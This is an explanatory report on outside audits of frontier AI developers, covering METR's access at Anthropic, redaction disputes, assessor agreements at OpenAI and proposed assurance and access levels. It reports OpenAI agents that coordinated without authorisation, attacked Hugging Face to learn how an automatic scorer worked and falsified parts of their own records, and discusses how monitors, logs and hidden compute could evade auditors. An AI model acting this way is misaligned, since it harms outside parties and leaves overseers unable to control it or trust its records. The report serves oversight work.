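METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. CNA gave customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. Readers would then know that the two sides disagreed, but could not tell which was right. Under the proposal by Brundage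 and colleagues, an arbitrator would decide such disputes.

Anthropic does not offer these terms to every evaluator. It is developing three levels of access and expects newer partners to get less until they show that they can keep secrets and do the work.

| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Known participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material that Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
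| 2 | More information | Their findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly | None named |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at level 2 | METR |

Anthropic has good reason to be cautious at first with people it doesn't know. But an evaluator at level 1 who hopes for promotion has a reason to soften criticism of the company, and the public may never see a harsher report. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished.

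Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and simulated attacks. Anthropic says it requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, but Clubic reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase. Anthropic responds that government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

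The six-person METR team has binding confidentiality obligations and works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. METR (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public information to material that only certain staff may know. These precautions are necessary because an evaluator with inside access is another target for thieves. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a digital key for public AI models from METR in 2026 and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

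### Which parts of security are covered

The right to publish on "incidents" and "practices" is broad enough to cover a break-in or an agent that attacks an outside computer. METR's work so far has been mostly on the models' own behaviour and less on protection against theft.

| Area | METR's position |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by Anthropic's agents | Covered by the right to report on risks and incidents |
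| Monitoring of agents | A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of it in March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities |
| Training and safeguards | Anthropic says an evaluator's access should extend to both |
| Theft of model weights | The announced terms neither name nor exclude it, and METR has published no detailed check |
| Customer data | Excluded from access |
| Model architecture | Excluded unless Anthropic approves a particular request |

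An auditor without access to customer data could still audit how well Anthropic protects it, for example by checking who has permission to open customers' conversations. Lacking details of the architecture would be harder to work around in some cases, such as if METR needed to know whether a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning out of sight. The six can then ask for the details, but Anthropic decides whether to share them.

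The gap concerning model weights matters more for a security audit. METR reviewed two sections of the August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research, while SecureBio reviewed the chapter on weapons. Neither organisation announced a review of the section on weight security. The six employees may have enough access to check Anthropic's list of approved people against its permission system. But an organisation that specialises in evaluating models chose them, so they may lack the skills to test the network as a foreign intelligence service would.

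Anthropic's announced terms set no deadline for answering or repairing a finding. A GAO recommendation, by contrast, has a 180-day deadline for a reply and is checked later. Anthropic revised its risk reports after METR's earlier reviews, but correcting a document is easier than changing how a company works. METR could use its access to re-examine an old problem and publish its findings, but, like BP's monitor, it could not compel a repair.

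### The redacted report of November

METR published its reviews of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. On 5 November it also released a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It is unclear whether the six embedded employees contributed to either review.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR had worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year of work at those rates gives:

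12 months × 1.9 ≈ 23 months of progress at the old pace (range 18 to 34)

Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold speed-up in its technical description of another model. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which outsiders could not have tested. METR also estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was uncertain. Employees had claimed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. In May, it had already criticized how Anthropic used a staff survey.

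Readers could check little of this because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. According to a German translation of its statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

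Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that an explanation of the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR.

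That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the redactions removed the analysis readers most needed. METR said it had seen no evidence of major obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but that it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of these obstacles, so outside researchers could not examine the point on which METR was least sure. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the secrets public, but in October METR was the only organisation with the highest level of access.

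McCandlish said the study had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The wide right to redact in that study is therefore not evidence that Anthropic broke its October promise to keep redactions narrow. A better test of that promise will be the embedded team's first report that criticises Anthropic on a subject the company would like to keep private.

The study also led to a question about whether Anthropic was complying with its own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy, "in the coming weeks", a timetable Anthropic had set itself.

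### Six people and a bank

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while designing their own tests, and to leave some areas unexamined. He called the arrangement a pilot and wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models became more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

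Six people can do a lot of interviewing. If each spoke to two employees a day, they could match the Baker panel's 700 interviews in about 12 weeks:

700 ÷ (6 × 2) ≈ 58 working days

But they would have no time left to read incident reports or test systems. The centre that inspected Huawei's software had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and could still offer only limited assurance about one company's products. METR's team can do useful work if it chooses a few questions and says plainly which areas it did not examine. METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its report.

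Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. It conceded the comparison was imperfect. Krell thought the comparison worked against the company, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Rotation matters because examiners who share an office with bank staff for years may become reluctant to embarrass them.

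Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, and a bank cannot dismiss them after a harsh report, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic has signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent evaluation, but the accord does not specify how it should work.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent, citing ties between Anthropic and the AI safety movement from which METR came. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. It had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to pay for ordinary use of the models, but it could not buy a desk at Anthropic or the right to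 read the company's internal files. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know such privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so.

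## Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI let METR into its offices before Anthropic did. In the summer of 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days there investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. They started 16 days after the attack ended, while the company was still working out what had happened.

In July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents seem to have attacked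 mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

### What the investigators could ask

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the exercises had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the unauthorised message boards that, according to OpenAI, agents had used during training since May, and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

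The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR had earlier proposed a much wider inquiry for such incidents. The Decoder reported that this inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation was of the narrower kind, and could establish what the agents had done but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

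As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models. This was worth about $400,000, and METR used it to analyse the records. It was little reward, but METR could not have carried out the investigation in the same form if OpenAI had refused to provide it.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and the company decided what to hand over. They also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers too. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

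### Checking for missing records

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned, and then about 200 more. The company had selected the transcripts, so METR needed to know what was missing. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' main message board and tried to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those.

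OpenAI repeated the search more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then tried a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It invited the investigators back a third time and gave them a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR's search located the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. If the set had still lacked the authors of 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would seldom have looked so complete:

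chance of missing at most one = 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 4%

An auditor of any company can use this test when the company chooses the records, as long as there is a second source to sample from. The test was limited in this case because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, and the agents had sometimes communicated elsewhere. METR believed those other channels carried only a small share of the relevant messages.

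METR learned only on its third visit, when it had fuller data, that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though every case it spotted was a small test. The original plan allowed only two days on site, and a report written after that would have missed the falsification.

OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits. After the first visit, METR wrote in its draft that it could not draw confident conclusions, and after the second, that it might be missing important events. Both times OpenAI responded by offering more access. OpenAI's replies made METR's report more accurate, whereas Huawei had used its right of reply to reject correct findings.

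### AI agents as investigators

Three people could not have read the records. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. At an assumed average of 2 million tokens, three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need most of a lifetime:

1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 7.8 million minutes, or about 65 years of full-time work

METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the agents' reports were often as hard to follow as the records. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother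 Jones.

A second problem was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an action was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its analysis agents but was not confident that it would have detected any. An openly available model from another developer, running on OpenAI's machines, might have reduced this risk, though its analysis might have been weaker.

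These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. METR could count messages and trace their authors by fairly mechanical methods, but its account of why the agents joined the attack relied on AI classifications that it had no time to inspect closely. METR warns readers of this in the report.

### What OpenAI removed or changed

OpenAI commented on METR's drafts four times between 2 and 24 August, two days before publication. METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

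METR says OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed figures on transcript length, how often the agents' computing environments had restarted, and some background on how the internal model was trained and used. METR considered the restart details immaterial. The loss of the model's background probably matters more, because anyone trying to explain why the model behaved as it did would start with its training.

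METR stated, as it did in its *Frontier Risk Report*, that there were no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The noted redactions could still leave out important information.

Besides influencing the redactions, OpenAI's comments led METR to make corrections and change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR disclosed that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had affected its judgment during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. Few auditors admit to this pressure, but readers still can't tell which sentences METR softened.

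OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and METR had not seen it in advance. It is unclear whether OpenAI has given its own account of the changes it requested. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains in general terms that the company reviews and approves outside assessments to protect confidential information and ensure that the facts are right.

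The contract extracts published with that statement went further, requiring assessors to get written approval before publishing. They also treated the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. Under the August terms, METR could at least tell readers what kind of material was missing.

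### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond this and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

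Balesni and Korbak both linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke to them too much. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR but had not told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

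The public evidence doesn't establish who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. Korbak could have told METR something that OpenAI considered secret while sincerely believing that the inquiry required it. Companies must be able to punish leaks, or they won't give outsiders access to their secrets. But an employee whose job is to answer an auditor's questions needs to know beforehand what he may say. OpenAI could have shown the rule and the evidence of a breach to an independent lawyer, who could have confirmed a violation without revealing the information.

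The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, asking the company to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between them and its staff. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. The former employees also warned that the dismissals had made their old colleagues afraid to speak.

Such fear would weaken an audit even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Suppose that two of the people an auditor interviews know that a monitoring system failed for a month. If each has a 60% chance of mentioning it, the auditor will probably find out. If fear cuts that chance to 10%, the auditor probably won't (all figures invented):

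without fear: 1 − 0.4² = 84%

with fear: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

The auditor can't tell from the interviews which situation applies, because frightened employees and employees with nothing to report give the same answers. Silence also weakens the written evidence, because an auditor who has to request each set of records depends on someone to mention that it exists.

Promises of anonymity protect interviewees less when there are few of them. The Baker panel could hide a refinery worker's remark among hundreds of interviews, but METR spoke to only nine researchers. A manager who knew their jobs might guess who had said what.

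### The agreements of 16 November

Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but it didn't. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models and the methods used to evaluate them. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

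OpenAI says the four assessors can use some of the resources its own researchers have, including source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on the assessment. The terms of the agreements vary a great deal, and thezvi quotes several of them from the organisations' own announcements.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring training runs, debugging and improving alignment |
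| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models, training data, test results, and monitoring and intervention records | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
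| Choice of interviewees | OpenAI approves a list, and Apollo may ask to add people | Unclear | OpenAI approves the researchers | Unclear |
| Publication and redaction | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI | Will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

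Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but it can't investigate a suspicion in another run without a new agreement. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the two sides had not yet settled the scope.

Apollo's independence is the most clearly defined of the four. If its six people work full time for four months, they will put in about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators in August. Apollo can also explain how any redaction affects its conclusions and what readers can no longer check.

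Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, because its main readers will be the OpenAI researchers it is helping. The work may well make the models safer. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An assessor has a conflict of interest when a client might buy it, although turning down such an offer is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

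### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could check the monitor's logs and report any gap it found there. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

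It is worth checking what employees say, because an engineer may misremember the week or not know that a second monitor was running. A formal statement also makes it harder for the company to disown the fact later. GAO also asks officials to confirm key facts, but it can report what an interview revealed without the agency's consent.

The rule works worst on questions of culture, where there are often no logs. The Baker panel relied partly on interviews when it criticised BP's leadership. Under Apollo's terms, a similar account of managers ignoring warnings would need supporting documents or the endorsement of the managers' employer. OpenAI might attest to unflattering facts, but it has less reason to do so when the only other source is someone afraid to speak.

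Asking for an attestation could also expose the source. If only three approved engineers work on a monitor and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that the monitor failed, OpenAI can narrow the likely source to those three. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking several questions at once, including some it already knows the answers to.

### "Employee-like access"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more than this. On 12 September, after Anthropic said it would bring evaluators inside the company, he pledged to give outside assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

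Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management would have to let management know before making it.

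The restriction on Slack matters because employees are unlikely to have written old messages with an auditor in mind. An auditor who wanted to know whether anyone had worried about a model before its release could read what colleagues wrote at the time, instead of asking them to recall it in front of an outsider. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep some of those messages private, since they may contain legal advice, customers' information or personal matters. A supervised search for messages about a particular incident would be less intrusive than full access and would still give assessors evidence that interviews cannot.

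Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual members of the assessors' teams. It also reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and that nobody had a good answer.

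METR had described the access it considered adequate in an October proposal for assessing the alignment of a developer's models. It wanted a broad survey of misalignment that would include internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. It thought assessors running independent experiments should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that it had agreed to something "less expansive".

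OpenAI responded that it was running a pilot in a field without established standards. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. She also said that assessors could ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to its safety claims.

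That is a reasonable defence of the agreements as a first step. Even Nathan Calvin, who called METR's part extremely narrow, considered them reasonable collaborations. But the agreements don't fulfil Altman's pledge. An ordinary employee can message a colleague without the company's approval, and METR's team at Anthropic has roughly the same access as that company's own risk staff. OpenAI instead connected the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord calls for independent assessment of safety controls, which is much easier to satisfy than the pledge.

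### Theft, internal rules and repairs

The subjects announced in November do not include protection against theft. Apollo and METR will see some of OpenAI's monitoring records, but these concern how its models behave, not whether an intruder could copy the weights. The August investigation also excluded the extent of the security breach, even though agents had obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. An outside team with the right skills could have examined how the agents got that access.

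thezvi objected that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The omission is not quite total. One of the claims Apollo will examine is that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, and its team will see records of the steps OpenAI took during training. If OpenAI's policy required a particular check, Apollo might notice that it was missing. But nobody has the job of taking OpenAI's published commitments one by one and looking for evidence that the company kept each of them.

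Follow-up is just as uncertain. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors included time to fix findings before publication. The November protocols also provide for a disclosure period. A delay makes sense when publishing a weakness would help someone exploit it. But the public may then first hear of a problem when told that OpenAI has solved it, so an assessor should test the repair before the report comes out and say whether it worked.

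The planned second assessments would be a good time to check repairs. METR had tested OpenAI's monitoring once before November, and a broader test could begin by repeating whatever succeeded against the monitors the first time. Transluce could return in 2027 to see whether OpenAI had filled the gaps that Transluce found in the alignment tests. Neither organisation has an announced duty to check repairs, and both return visits depend on OpenAI agreeing to the terms.

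## Proposals for auditing companies with proprietary models

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated different terms with almost every assessor, so readers can't easily compare the results. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale in January 2026. Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) at the same time, as Fortune (2026) reported. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he argues that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that its developers should not check their own work.

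Some of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be among the auditors. They know the practical problems well, but they would also gain from more demand for audits.

### Why audit the whole company

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described much narrower assessments of particular claims about a model. Because the question is narrow, a small team with the right skills can answer it in weeks, and the company has to reveal little.

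Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company that developed it. A developer runs many models, and the auditor may have tested the safest one. Staff may relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps. A company with a well-defended public service may leave its stored weights exposed.

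The proposal covers a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters because a developer could train a model without announcing it but would still need chips.

### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures how confident an auditor can be in their conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's defences are very poor.

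| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months: several versions to query, filters that can be switched off, a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices, for months: some model internals, samples of logs, decision and incident records, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this product |
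| AAL-3, high | Every model, process and decision, for several years, with live monitoring and access to internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus surprise inspections, logs that reveal tampering and tests of the chips, by several separately chosen teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

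Suppose a company switches off a monitoring system for one week in a year. An auditor at AAL-1 who reads the monitoring policy would learn nothing about the gap. An auditor at AAL-2 who picks 10 weeks of logs at random would probably miss it too:

chance of picking the right week = 10 ÷ 52 ≈ 19%

If the company picks the weeks, the chance could be zero. At AAL-3, the live feed would show the gap as it happened, and at AAL-4, the auditors should also notice if the company faked the feed.

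Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate very roughly that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. METR's October arrangement with Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2 on the subjects it covers, because METR can see a great deal inside the company but can't examine whatever it likes.

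### Correcting facts without changing conclusions

The company could comment at fixed points in the audit by correcting errors in the draft findings, supplying evidence the auditors had missed and responding to their preliminary conclusions. The auditors would document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record so that readers could see how the auditors dealt with them.

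Auditors could also write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they start testing, which would make it harder for a company to complain later that a threshold it had failed was too strict. If a company refused access without an adequate reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, which is called drawing an adverse inference. Financial auditors already have rules for this. An adverse inference would give an auditor without legal powers some leverage, provided that the refusal appears in the published report.

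Brundage and colleagues expect companies to be able to repair faults before the results are published. Early repairs protect the public sooner, but a report that left out the repaired faults would make a careless company look careful. METR avoided this problem in May by recommending the version of its review that kept Anthropic's mistake on record. An audit report could do the same by listing each fault with the date of its repair.

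### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They wrote that with significant investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain.

The hardest problem is establishing that the company has hidden nothing important. Someone could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or disable a safety feature with a small change to the software. An auditor can search for large secret projects by comparing the computing power a company has with the work it reports. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, and its declared projects explain 95% of their use over 90 days:

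unexplained use = 10,000 × 90 × 5% = 45,000 chip-days

That is enough to run 1,500 chips for a month. The auditor could rule out only hidden training runs larger than this. Removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less computing than training it, so the auditor could miss that too. The company also keeps the records of chip use, so AAL-4 would require hardware that auditors can check for tampering.

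Researchers have tested some of the necessary technology on a small scale. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but such proofs still need too much computing power to be practical for large systems. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a method that hides confidential details of the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. They used it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

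Auditors could begin with simpler methods, such as placing evaluators inside the company or rewarding whistleblowers who report hidden computing. These methods would not rule out a well-organised deception, but they would make one riskier.

The models may also deceive auditors. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. By July, OpenAI's agents were falsifying parts of their own records, although the cases METR spotted were all small tests. An auditor who relies on logs that an agent can edit therefore has to consider who wrote the logs as well as who provided them.

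### How far into the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of the access that evaluators need to test models for dangerous capabilities. Their names are confusingly similar to those of the assurance levels, but access levels describe what a company gives an evaluator, while assurance levels describe how much confidence the conclusions deserve. An evaluator with the deepest access to one model might still know nothing about the physical security of the data centre.

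| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query it, including versions without safety training; read its chain of thought; switch filters off | Its standing instructions, general facts about training data, and how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 working days |
| AL2, grey-box | Also train it further, and see how likely it considers each possible next token | Also how the company ran its own tests, and the settings and tools used | At least 20 working days |
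| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change its internal calculations | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and staff access rules | More than 20 working days |

Deeper access helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions would probably never see it in 1,000 attempts:

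0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

An evaluator who can see the token probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only for the wordings they think to check. Further training can reveal abilities that safety training had hidden rather than removed. With white-box access, evaluators can also look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour and that questioning often misses. The evidence for white-box methods comes from openly available models, because outside evaluators had not yet tried them on a proprietary one.

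One kind of access cannot always replace another. A team with five days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents, and even full knowledge of the training data may not reveal a backdoor. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. Outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving evaluators four weeks instead would require no new technology, though it might delay a release.

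### When the evidence is a trade secret

The details that prove a risk may also be useful to a company's rivals. Token probabilities make evaluators' tests more accurate, but evaluators can sometimes use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A breakdown of the training data helps to show what a model could have learned about dangerous pathogens, but it would also help a competitor copy the company's methods. A record of a successful attack on a safeguard proves that the safeguard is weak and shows other people how to defeat it.

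The simplest way to protect confidential information is for auditors to read documents on the company's premises, where the files stay on monitored machines and auditors take no copies home. But auditors can still remember an important training method. On-site work also suits reading better than testing, because evaluators need their own software and the company might watch them use it.

A small cleared team reduces the number of people who could leak a secret. Companies considering a merger already use such teams, whose members see confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. But a small team also has fewer people to spot mistakes. Dividing the information among several auditors makes it more secure, but then nobody may put the warnings together, as happened at Davis-Besse and Y-12. At least one lead auditor should therefore see everything,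 even though that auditor becomes a better target for spies.

If an auditor writes both a full and a redacted report, the company's directors can act on details that the public can't see. Outsiders have to trust the auditor that the redacted version is fair, so this approach works least well when experts disagree about the hidden evidence. METR's November study of Anthropic had this problem, and a second team with the same access could have reduced it.

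Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The systems could cover far more material than human readers, but METR's experience with AI analysts at OpenAI is discouraging. Auditors would need to check a random sample of summaries against the originals, so someone would still have to read some of the sensitive documents. The summaries are therefore better used to help the cleared team choose what to read than to replace the team.

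### Auditors as a security risk

An evaluator who has studied a developer's filters knows how to get past them, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A small non-profit may also be easier to steal from than a large AI company.

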